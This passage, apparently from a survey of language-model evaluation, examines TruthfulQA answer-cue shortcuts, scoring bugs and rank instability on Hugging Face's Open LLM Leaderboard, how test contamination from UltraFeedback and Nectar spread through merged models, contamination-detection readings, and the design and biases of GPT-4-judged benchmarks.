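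*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) later found that the wording of the options gives away many of the answers in a version of TruthfulQA with one true answer among several false ones. TurnTrout used two rules, which were to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well and to pick the odd one out. If three options say in different words that a song is about drugs and the fourth says it is about lost innocence, the fourth is probably right. He calculated that these rules could score 79.6% without the question, and a working implementation got about two thirds right.

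This criticism applies less to the leaderboard than it may seem to, because the odd-one-out rule requires comparing all the options, and the leaderboard's program scored each answer separately. TruthfulQA's creators also released a new version with only two options per question, and nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it than on the old one. If the extra options had been helping models guess, scores would more likely have fallen.

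Clues within a single answer are more worrying. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in the two-option version, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached 83% by fine-tuning a small language model to choose between the two options with the question hidden.

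So DPO could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by making it more likely to contradict the questioner or hedge, without adding to its knowledge. Neither group tested whether this happens. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use such clues when it can see the question, and Namjoo and colleagues note that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. Still, a higher score doesn't show that a model has become more truthful unless someone also checks what it writes.

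### Faults in the scoring code

In mid-2023, users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was far below the one Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated the gap by comparing three programs on the same questions. The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's HELM required the correct letter to be the most probable next token in the model's whole vocabulary. The leaderboard's program, the Harness by the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full options, letter and text together.

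| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

On MMLU, Falcon-40B was 3.9 points ahead of LLaMA-65B under the Harness but 7.8 points behind it under the original program. LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower under the Harness than under the original program, which lowered its four-test average by 3.7 points. Hugging Face switched to an updated Harness that matched the original program. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) noted that scores reported elsewhere were still hard to compare because developers used non-standard prompts.

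DROP, the test behind most of Neural-Chat's gain, stayed on the leaderboard for only about three weeks. Its program cut answers off only at a period, so a capable model would often give the right number, start a new line and then make up another passage in the format of the prompt's examples. The extra words lowered its score, so some good models scored worse than weaker ones. When Hugging Face cut the stored answers off at the line break instead, the DROP scores became consistent with those on the other tests. Hugging Face removed the test because a proper fix would have required re-running more than half of the examples.

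GSM8K had a bug too. In *About GSM8K Scores*, a user called Weyaxi asked why some models' scores were rising sharply. The staff replied that they were re-running about 150 models that had scored much too low.

Outsiders could find these faults because the code was open. Until someone noticed them, a developer comparing two training methods could easily have been measuring how well each method's output suited the scoring program.

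### How stable the ranks were

Even without bugs, the ranking depended on arbitrary details of the format. In one experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. When the correct answer was always A, Llama 2 7B rose from last place among the 11 models to first, scoring 66%. When it was always D, the same model scored 23%, slightly less than guessing would. Of the 55 pairs of models, 15 changed order when all the correct answers moved to A.

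A normal test spreads the correct answers across the letters, so much of a model's bias toward particular letters cancels out. But the experiment showed that chat training can change which letters a model favors. The chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 5.2 points higher than the base model when the correct answer was always C, but 14.7 points lower when the correct answer was always A.

A more realistic change, shuffling the options, moved Yi-6B from third place to ninth on three subjects where the order has no bearing on the correct answer. Together these subjects have only about 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of almost 3 points and chance may explain part of the drop. Yi-6B also fell to seventh or eighth on the full test when the researchers replaced the option letters with rare symbols or showed the model one option at a time. Mistral 7B never moved by more than two places.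 Small edits to the instructions, such as writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", had little effect on the rankings.

These results matter most when the gap between two models' scores is small. Llama 2 70B stayed well ahead of Llama 2 7B under most of the format changes, but a DPO model's lead of one or two points over its rivals may be due to the test format.

### Models that had practiced for the test

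Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that some models had overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but they could not check because the training data were secret. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found a way around this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They studied developers who train on material that resembles a test, such as lettered multiple-choice questions or worked math problems. This practice is not cheating, and it differs from contamination because the training data need not include the actual test questions.

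Models released after November 2023 did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older models with the same amount of pretraining computation. Fine-tuning all the models on the same practice material largely removed the newer models' advantage. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally show a model one option at a time, newer models had no clear advantage until the tests were rewritten as lettered questions in the style of MMLU.

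The leaderboard did not adjust for how much practice models had with exam questions during training. If one developer's instruction data contain many exam questions and another's contain only conversations, the first developer's model will probably get the higher average, whichever preference method each developer uses afterwards. This effect should cancel out when both methods start from the same SFT model and use the same preference data.

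### The average as evidence for new methods

Papers on new training methods still used the average as an outcome measure. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no new preference labels. SPIN treats the existing answers in an SFT dataset as chosen and the model's own answers to the same prompts as rejected. It trains on these pairs with a loss much like DPO's, then repeats the process with the improved model.

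Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to Zephyr's SFT model and raised its six-test average from 58.14 to 63.16. Because the comparison starts from the same model, the gain is much better evidence about the method than a leaderboard position would be. However, GSM8K and TruthfulQA each contributed more than 10 of the roughly 30 points gained across the six tests, and those are the two tests on which a change in answer style could matter most. The paper also reports that SPIN can outperform DPO trained with GPT-4's preference labels, but a few points on such an average are rather weak evidence for that claim.

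Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) of the Korean company Upstage used only the four original tests in *sDPO*. Their method splits the preference data into portions and runs DPO on each in turn, using the model from the previous round as the new reference. Their 10.7-billion-parameter model averaged about 74, against about 73 for Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, which is more than four times as large. Mixtral scored higher on MMLU, and the smaller model's higher average came mainly from TruthfulQA. Because that test makes up a quarter of the average, a method can look like a general improvement when it has mostly changed how a model ranks answers about misconceptions.

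Kim and colleagues included a more useful comparison, with ordinary DPO on the same data. Their variant scored between one and two points higher.

### The second version and the end of the leaderboard

By June 2024 many models had reached human-level scores on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and some had been trained on data very close to the tests, so Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard. The new tests covered harder general knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition math, reasoning (MuSR and BBH), and following instructions such as "include keyword x" (IFEval). None of them replaced TruthfulQA, so the average no longer included a test of truthfulness.

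Hugging Face also began rescaling each test's scores before averaging them, so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. Suppose model A gets 0 on a written math test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B gets 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But random guessing would score about 50 on the second test, so A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, which puts B ahead, 5 to 2.

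The first results suggested that the average was a poor measure of alignment. The base model Qwen1.5-110B ranked one place above its own chat version. Llama 3 70B's chat version scored 4.92 on GPQA, compared with 19.67 for the base model. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge, but a multiple-choice score alone can't distinguish lost knowledge from a changed response to the format. On math, chat versions sometimes did considerably worse than their base models, apparently because they wrote too much.

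Some of the math failures were errors in the leaderboard's scoring. The program required every solution to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and marked many correct answers wrong because they were worded differently. Chat models were especially likely to deviate from this format. A user called SandInTheDunes had pointed out a large gap in math scores between the base and chat versions of one Qwen model in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*.

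*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes how, in February 2025, Hugging Face used a better program to rescore all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. The average model gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324 problems, or 4.66 points. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put the final answer in a box that the old program couldn't read. The top four models overall kept their places, but some others rose by 200 places or more.

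A month later, on March 14, burtenshaw of Hugging Face announced that the company had retired the leaderboard, and recommended a range of specialized leaderboards instead. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard had evaluated over 11,000 models since 2023. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company launched Community Evals, which lets each benchmark host its own leaderboard and collects scores from the models' pages.

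The tests remained in use after the leaderboard closed. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a November 2025 comparison of preference datasets, reports results on these suites. The scoring problem has also persisted, and in June 2026 *Every Eval Ever* again described evaluation programs that produce diverging scores.

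## Test questions in training data, and how merged models spread them

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six tests, including TruthfulQA. In late 2023, users learned that UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2, contained TruthfulQA's questions, as did a second popular dataset. By then hobbyists had repeatedly merged models trained on these datasets, and many of the top-ranked small models descended from them.

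### The UltraFeedback and Nectar discussions

Nathan Lambert, who had worked on two of the affected models, gave the first warning in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a post on the leaderboard's forum under the username natolambert. He pointed out that Zephyr and a model then being built at the Allen Institute for AI had both been trained on UltraFeedback. He thought this probably gave them an unrealistic boost, and he wasn't sure how to filter such models out. Hugging Face asked for a list of models to flag, but nobody posted one, and the staff closed the discussion for inactivity.

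UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts include every TruthfulQA question by design. These questions make up little more than 1% of the dataset.

In December 2023 a user called HDiffusion raised the matter again in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Nectar, the dataset of GPT-4-ranked answers used to train Starling-7B, labels the source of each example, so anyone could look up the ones from TruthfulQA. Participants in the discussion soon listed ten models, mostly from the leaderboard's top 20, that seemed to trace back to one of the two datasets. Hugging Face's staff tested the models, reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA, and decided to flag them and hide flagged models by default.

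SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and its fine-tune, meow, soon came off the list of ten. The Korean company Upstage had trained SOLAR on a copy of UltraFeedback from which the Allen Institute had removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Of the remaining eight, only LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO was trained directly on Nectar. The other seven were merges or fine-tunes that apparently descended from LeoScorpius, although the link was a guess for two whose model pages had disappeared.

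Hugging Face had dealt with simpler cases before. In *Suspiciously High TruthfulQA of Fredithefish/ReasonixPajama-3B-HF*, pankajmathur noticed that a small model's TruthfulQA score of 55.42 was out of line even with models ten times its size. The developer confirmed that it had been trained on parts of ARC and TruthfulQA, and Hugging Face flagged it. People who merged models usually couldn't confirm whether this had happened, because they didn't know what their models' ancestors had been trained on.

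The leak does not undermine the main evidence for Zephyr and Tülu 2, which was GPT-4's grades on other questions. But a high TruthfulQA score from a model trained on UltraFeedback is no longer good evidence that DPO makes models more truthful. Someone could easily have measured the leak's effect by repeating Zephyr's DPO stage on a cleaned copy of the data and comparing the TruthfulQA scores. Cleaned copies existed, and YodelJudo, in *TruthfulQA contamination*, asked the developers of one affected model whether they would retrain on one. Nobody in the leaderboard discussions reported such a comparison.

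### Leaked questions and leaked answers

Training data may contain a test's questions alone or with their answers. To compare the two cases, a user in *Eval models for data contamination?* searched for test questions in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The user sorted the questions into those that did not appear there, those that appeared without the answer, and those that appeared with it, then scored three models on each group.

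On HellaSwag, the models scored 4 to 6 points higher on questions that had leaked with their answers than on clean ones. On MMLU, they scored slightly lower on questions leaked with answers than on clean ones, and 10 to 12 points lower on questions leaked without answers. Seeing a question in advance can hardly make a model that much worse at it. The groups contained different questions, and some were probably harder. These numbers don't support the user's summary that models gain 10 points on contaminated data.

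*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) avoids this problem by contaminating models on purpose. The study trained several models on test data and measured how many points they gained. Even its milder recipe had large effects:

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +26.0 | +12.5 | +5.3 | +5.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | +30.2 | +37.1 | +9.4 | +3.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | +8.8 | +2.1 | +3.9 | +8.4 |
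| Yi-1.5 34B | +17.4 | +6.5 | +5.5 | +15.6 |

For three of the four models, scores rose more on TruthfulQA than on the other tests in the table. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so a contaminated model does not look damaged in other ways.

UltraFeedback falls somewhere between the two kinds of leak. The released dataset lists TruthfulQA's reference answers in separate fields, and GPT-4 had access to them when it rated the four models' answers to each question. DPO trains only on the models' answers, but GPT-4 would tend to rate an answer higher if it agreed with the true reference answers, and the rejected answer would sometimes repeat a myth. DPO on such a pair therefore trains the model on a test question, with a fairly reliable signal of which answer is correct. The gain was probably smaller than in the deliberate experiment, but nobody knows by how much.

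If a leak adds a moderate 9 points to a model's TruthfulQA score and changes nothing else, the six-test average rises by 9/6 = 1.5 points. Vicuna's 30.2 points would raise it by 5.0. Near the top of a list of thousands of models, neighbors were often only tenths of a point apart, so even 1.5 points could move a model up many places.

The effect is also easy to overestimate. One user, Phil337, argued that the flagged merge go-bruins-v2.1.1 had an average of 75 but a "real" score of about 66. He said that other Mistral fine-tunes were better at science questions, truthfulness and math, despite scoring at least 5 points lower on those three tests. Because the average covers six tests, inflating three of them by 5 points each would add only 2.5 points. A 9-point gap would require inflating each of the three by 18 points. Still, 2.5 points would be enough to explain the model's lead over Mixtral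 8x7B-Instruct, a much larger model, which averaged 72.6.

### Searching the training data

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024) collected 566 entries on contamination from 23 contributors. It distinguishes methods that search the training data from methods that examine the model. A search gives the clearest evidence, as it did with UltraFeedback, but requires access to the data. The entries show that Common Crawl contains questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and Winogrande, so a base model may have been trained on test questions before anyone fine-tunes it.

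Searches for test questions in training data usually look for long runs of identical words, so they miss questions that someone has rephrased, as LMSYS (2023) pointed out. LMSYS proposed using a language model to look for rephrased questions instead, and found many overlaps with popular tests in public training data.

This finding started a dispute about MetaMath, a math dataset used to train many leaderboard models. Its developers had made new training examples partly by rephrasing questions from GSM8K. In *Discussion thread*, Hugging Face's clefourrier at first assumed all models fine-tuned on MetaMath were contaminated. One of MetaMath's developers replied that the team had used only GSM8K's training questions, which are meant for training, and had published all its data and code for anyone to check. By then LMSYS had found that some of GSM8K's test questions closely resembled its training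 questions. Clefourrier looked at the examples, thought the resemblance fairly mild, and concluded that people could keep using MetaMath. If some test questions turned out to be duplicates, Hugging Face could drop them and recompute everyone's scores.

### Testing the model itself

For most models on the leaderboard, the training data were unknown. Users therefore turned to a program by Weijia Shi, a co-author of a detection method called Min-K% Prob. The idea behind the method is that a text contains few surprises for a model that has trained on it. To measure this, take the k% of tokens in the text that the model finds least likely, and average their log-probabilities:

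$$\text{MinK}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here x is the text, and E is the set of its k% least likely tokens. For a question with 50 tokens and k = 20, E has ten tokens. If the model gives each of these a probability of 0.01, their average log probability is −4.6. If training on the question has raised each probability to 0.2, the average is −1.6, which is a much stronger sign that the model has seen the text before.

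But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them, because they are simple or follow a common format. The program therefore needs a reference model, ideally one that hasn't seen the test. A question that both models predict easily is probably just an easy text, but one that only the tested model predicts easily may have been in its training data. The program computes one result per question and prints the share of questions whose result is below 0.1. According to its instructions, a share above 0.85 means that the model has very likely trained on the test.

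One user ran the program on trinity-v1, one of the flagged merges, with Mistral 7B as the reference, and got a reading of 0.95 on GSM8K. This means that 95% of the questions fell below the program's cutoff. It does not mean that 95% of the questions had leaked, or that the chance of contamination was 95%. To interpret the number, one has to know what other models get:

| Model | Reference model | Reading on GSM8K |
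|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 0.96 |
| trinity-v1 | Mistral 7B | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B, the base model | LLaMA 7B | 0.91 |
| Tess-XS-v1.2, not under suspicion | Mistral 7B | 0.80 |
| Tess-XS-v1.2 again | LLaMA 7B | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | SOLAR 10.7B, its base model | 0.70 |

Tess-XS was supposed to be an example of an uncontaminated model. It passed the contamination test with one reference model, but with LLaMA as the reference it scored higher for contamination than trinity-v1. The user who ran the second test suspected that LLaMA was too different from a Mistral fine-tune to serve as a reference. A fair test therefore requires knowing which base model a fine-tune came from, and for many merges nobody had recorded this.

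Yeyito, a volunteer who tested models for the community, reported the base model's reading of 0.91 in *Tool*. In these tests, most Mistral fine-tunes had readings of around 0.95 on GSM8K. Zephyr's reading was 0.7 to 0.8, lower than its base model's, which is hard to explain if the reading measures only how much of the test a model has seen. Yeyito asked people not to use the readings to accuse anyone of cheating, and eventually stopped testing because the computation was too expensive.

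The 0.85 threshold also had a weak basis. In *Worries that I have with this implementation*, a user asked where it came from and doubted that the code computed the measure in the paper. Yeyito could only reply that both the threshold and the calculation came from Shi's program. Yeyito had found the program accurate on models known to be clean or contaminated, but cited results for TruthfulQA, MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag and did not mention GSM8K. In *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), Upstage used a threshold of 0.9. Its model's contamination scores were 0.28 for TruthfulQA and 0.70 for GSM8K, and Upstage suggested that math datasets are similar enough to raise the score without a leak.

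The evidence against the models flagged in December 2023 was much stronger for TruthfulQA than for GSM8K. Documentation showed how TruthfulQA questions had reached the training data, and the program's readings were consistent with this. The GSM8K reading for trinity-v1 adds little evidence, because its base model had almost as high a reading.

Hugging Face came to a similar view of low readings in June 2024. In fblgit (2024), *FLAG*, the developer of UNA accused the Korean company Saltlux of contamination because its model luxia v1.2 had a GSM8K reading of 0.29 against version 1.0. Saltlux had not responded after a week, and Hugging Face agreed to flag the model. Saltlux then explained that the leaderboard's program had been cutting off answers at the first colon, so it had rebuilt its training data to avoid colons, and that it had also used data based on MetaMath. A new test against the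 actual base model gave 0.34, far below the threshold. Hugging Face removed the flag and noted that a model that learns a test's format can find its questions more probable even if none leaked.

Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, found that none of the techniques he tested could reliably tell contaminated math questions from clean ones, even when he combined them. He suspected that incidental leaks during pretraining leave fainter traces than fine-tuning on a test does.

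### How merging works

A merge combines models with the same architecture, and usually the same base model. A fine-tune of Mistral 7B, for example, is a list of about 7 billion numbers. Two such fine-tunes started from the same list, so the number in a given position has roughly the same function in both, and combining them position by position can work. A simple average of two models trained separately from scratch would normally produce nonsense.

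The simplest method is linear averaging:

$$\theta = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$$

Here θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of the two models, and t sets the mix. At t = 0.5 both count equally.

Many leaderboard merges used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which animators use to rotate objects smoothly. SLERP treats each block of parameters as an arrow and moves along the arc from one arrow to the other:

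$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_B$$

Ω (omega) is the angle between the arrows. Suppose both have length 1 and the angle is 60 degrees. The linear average at t = 0.5 has length 0.87, because the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a circle lies inside the circle. SLERP gives each arrow a weight of 0.577 instead of 0.5, so the result has length 1.

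For two fine-tunes of one base model, SLERP's length correction is usually tiny. Preference training often uses very small learning rates, so the two models' weight vectors remain almost parallel. If they are 2 degrees apart, an equal SLERP merge multiplies each vector by 0.5001 instead of 0.5, and the linear average is only 0.015% too short. If a SLERP merge of such models outperforms both parents, an ordinary average would probably have done about as well.

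SLERP combines only two models at a time, which encouraged people to build long chains of merges. MergeKit made merging easy. A user writes a short file naming the models, the method and the interpolation weight t, and the program combines the two sets of parameters and saves a new model. Merging needs no training data and computes no loss, so it takes very little compute compared with a DPO run.

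A merge also passes on what its parents learned, including test answers. Let θ_0 be the base model's parameters and d_A and d_B the changes that fine-tuning made to them. The average of the two models is then

$$\frac{\theta_A + \theta_B}{2} = \theta_0 + \frac{d_A + d_B}{2}$$

If two models are merged by averaging their parameters equally, and only one was trained on a test, the merged model keeps half of the parameter change from that training. Each further equal merge with a clean model halves what remains. But if both models carry the same change, the merged model keeps all of it. Scores don't rise in exact proportion to parameter changes, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that contamination should fade when people choose merge partners at random and persist when they choose them from the same contaminated family.

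In *Questionable results for the current top models*, one user thought that some fine-tunes scored high on TruthfulQA because they stuck to their claims, even false ones, and that merging them with their base model had lowered their scores a bit.

### Merging the highest scorers

According to Phil337, people merged the highest-scoring models to get a slightly higher score, and others then merged the results. Many also fine-tuned the models on contaminated data. By December 2023, some merges of merges had eight or more ancestors.

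This process resembles selective breeding for a higher leaderboard average. Anything that raises the average tends to accumulate, whether it is a real improvement, a leaked answer or a habit that suits the scoring program. Some inflation would occur even without leaks, because every generation is tested on the same questions. A merge that gets a few extra questions right by chance is more likely to become a parent, and its descendants may get the same questions right. Another user compared the board to a Kaggle data science competition after the test set has leaked. Someone else proposed that future tests have a second, unpublished set of questions to check the public scores.

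By January 2024, contaminated merges dominated the top of the 7B list. One source of the contamination was a pair of models, Garrulus and Turdus. Turdus's developer openly described it as "a less contaminated version" and reported that its scores on the five tests other than Winogrande were 0.2% higher than its parent's. Other people merged both models anyway. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, traced several merges to them, including a merge of a merge. He found that every 7B model with a higher average score than NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Hugging Face flagged the models he listed.

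### From Marcoroni to NeuralBeagle14

NeuralBeagle14 had a problem of its own. Its developer, Maxime Labonne, had written popular course material on building language models, and many people built on his work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user called rishiraj, who had made meow, described how an earlier model, Marcoroni-7B-v3, had escaped flagging. Others in the discussion followed its descendants down to Labonne's models. The main line runs as follows:

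| Model | How it was made |
|---|---|
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Merge that includes fblgit's una-cybertron-7b-v2 |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | DPO fine-tune of the model above |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Labonne's merge of Marcoroni with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Argilla's DPO fine-tune of the model above |
| Beagle14-7B | Labonne's merge of the model above with fblgit's UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 |
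| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Labonne's DPO fine-tune of the model above |

If every merge weighted its parents equally, about half of Marcoroni's changes would remain in Marcoro14 and about a quarter in Beagle14, not counting anything that came in through the other parents.

The case against Marcoroni was strong but indirect. Its parent was a merge whose name suggests that it included Starling, which had trained on Nectar. Hugging Face had also flagged a later version of una-cybertron, though not the one in this merge. Marcoroni's developers did not say what data they had used for DPO, and then deleted the model. Phil337 was wrong to argue that an honest DPO run could not have raised Marcoroni's TruthfulQA score 5 points above its parent's. A change in answer style can move this score a lot, and SPIN had raised it by more than 10 points without any new preference labels.

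Labonne accepted the criticism and wrote that all of these models should be flagged, "including mine of course". He said he was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models, and he was already rebuilding his merges from cleaner parent models, starting with Darewin-7B. He wanted the leaderboard to hide flagged models by default, but he wanted them kept on Hugging Face's site because they seemed to work better than the uncontaminated ones.

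Hugging Face usually left deleted models alone, so it did not flag Marcoroni itself, but it did flag some of Marcoroni's descendants. A list of flagged models in the leaderboard's code, which Habib updated in *flag model*, includes a merge of Marcoroni with go-bruins. Each flag required someone to check the model by hand. The staff saw better record-keeping as the real solution, but they had no way to make developers name a model's parents or training data.

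The records of models' ancestry were poor, as CultriX found out. CultriX, a self-described amateur, ran DPO on a merged model for about an hour to make MistralTrix-v1, which did well on the leaderboard. In a forum discussion about flagging MistralTrix-v1, another user first wrongly said that the model used a contaminated dataset, then traced it back through five ancestors to Nectar. Hugging Face had flagged both listed parents of the merged model that CultriX started from, but the flags linked to a discussion in which CultriX could find no earlier mention of either. One link in the ancestry was also doubtful, because the merge's page named quantum-v0.01 as a parent, while the documented ancestry belonged to quantum-dpo-v0.1, and nobody established whether these were the same model.

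Model cards could also be wrong. In *Questionable results for the current top models*, a user reported that a model card for MoMo-72B named the wrong base model. Smaug-72B had started from a model in the same series.

The models' shared ancestry also means that NeuralBeagle14's leaderboard rank can't show that DPO worked, even though Marcoroni, Argilla's model and NeuralBeagle14 all came out of DPO runs. Only a comparison between a model and its immediate parent could support that claim. Argilla's model and Marcoro14, for example, shared all their inherited contamination, so a difference in their scores could be evidence of the effect of Argilla's DPO run.

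### The case for the flagged models

Many people who used the flagged models liked them. One user, who wrote fantasy stories with chatbots, found go-bruins-v2.1.1 better than any other model they had tried, including ones with 20 billion parameters. Another preferred it for dialogue and humor. Phil337 agreed that these merges were more balanced than earlier fine-tunes such as Zephyr, which he thought failed badly at some tasks. But he found that go-bruins got nearly all of his hard questions wrong, while Mixtral got most of them right. Users were less happy with other merges. One who downloaded the Marcoroni and go-bruins merge when it was seventh on the leaderboard found that it couldn't follow basic instructions.

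These impressions are informal, and users knew which model they were talking to. The impressions also don't rule out contamination, because a merge can write good fiction and still have an inflated score on a test about misconceptions.

Most of the contamination was probably accidental. People downloaded a well-known dataset, or merged two models with good scores, and had no reason to look further. Even Hugging Face's own Zephyr team had used UltraFeedback. Contamination makes a score less accurate whether or not it is deliberate, but calling it cheating made people defensive. Fblgit called the flagging a witch hunt and argued that if Hugging Face flagged Intel's Neural-Chat over its math data, it would have to flag the whole top 50. His more substantial argument was that a few leaked math questions could not raise a model's ARC score by two points, so the models must have improved in other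 ways.

New questions can test whether a model's score is inflated by test questions in its training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new math problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that has really learned arithmetic should do equally well on both. Several model families, including Mistral and Phi, did worse on the new problems. The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one. The best commercial models showed little or no drop, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

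Some models' high GSM8K scores were therefore partly inflated but still reflected real ability. An 8-point drop on GSM8K lowers a six-test average by only 1.3 points, which can reorder models with close scores but can't make a strong model look weak. Because Mistral is on the list, if a DPO model built on it beats a PPO model built on Llama at math, part of the gap may come from test questions in Mistral's training data rather than from the alignment method.

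*ConStat* (2024) found inflated scores among the leaderboard's top merges. It compares a model's score on a test with its scores on rephrased or similar questions, using other models to estimate the normal difference. The scores of the three highest-ranked 7B models were inflated by more than 10% on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC. Inflation of about 10 points on three tests would add roughly 5 points to the leaderboard average. The inflation on ARC seriously weakens fblgit's argument. The paper suggests that choosing merges by their benchmark scores makes the inflation worse.

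Some models that were not merges also had inflated scores. *ConStat* estimates that the ARC score of Alibaba's official 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model was 12.6 points too high compared with similar tests, with a lower bound of 7.6.

Merging itself is a legitimate technique. In 2022, before the leaderboard existed, Wortsman and colleagues showed in *Model soups* that averaging several fine-tunes of one image model often improved accuracy without increasing the computation needed to run the model. In their most successful recipe, they added models to the average one at a time and kept each only if accuracy improved on held-out examples. They then tested the final model on data they had not used for selection. People merging models for the leaderboard usually used the same questions to choose the parent models and to judge the result.

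Hitit and colleagues tested merging on language models under equal conditions and measured a gain of one point. That looks modest, but it is worthwhile because merging takes only a few minutes of arithmetic.

Large developers later adopted model merging. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes averaging models from runs with different data or settings at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages. For Gemma 2, Google averaged models from runs with different settings. Unlike most people who merged models from the leaderboard, these developers had trained the models they merged and knew what data had gone into them.

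## Win rates given by AI judges

Zephyr and Tülu 2 owed their reputations mostly to GPT-4's grades rather than to fixed-answer tests. An AI judge can grade work that can't have an answer key, such as a short story or a travel plan, and it costs far less than human raters. By 2024, many papers on new preference-training methods relied mainly or entirely on such grades, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) noted in *Style Outweighs Substance*. Beliefs about DPO therefore depended heavily on what these judges reward.

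### How the three main tests work

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and every question has a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of all 160 grades.

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts without follow-ups. The tested model and a fixed opponent answer each prompt, and the judge compares the two answers, shown in random order. The opponent in the first version was an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which good chat models could beat about 90% of the time. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Its judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.4 and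 0.2 on three prompts, the win rate is 50%. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, for example, scored 71% on the first and 5% on the second.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge, a version of GPT-4, first writes its own answer to each prompt (*JudgeBench*, 2024). It then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. Arena-Hard repeats each comparison with the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model, and converts them into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry model.

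Swapping the order of the answers matters because judges favor certain positions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 compared pairs of very similar answers in both orders and gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. On math questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 trials when it graded directly, but in 6 of 20 when it had to solve the problem first.

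### Agreement with human raters

The case for MT-Bench rests on a comparison of GPT-4's judgments with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first question of each pair were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

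These six models ranged from LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy. When two models were close in quality, agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. A comparison between DPO and another method on the same base model is usually hard in this way.

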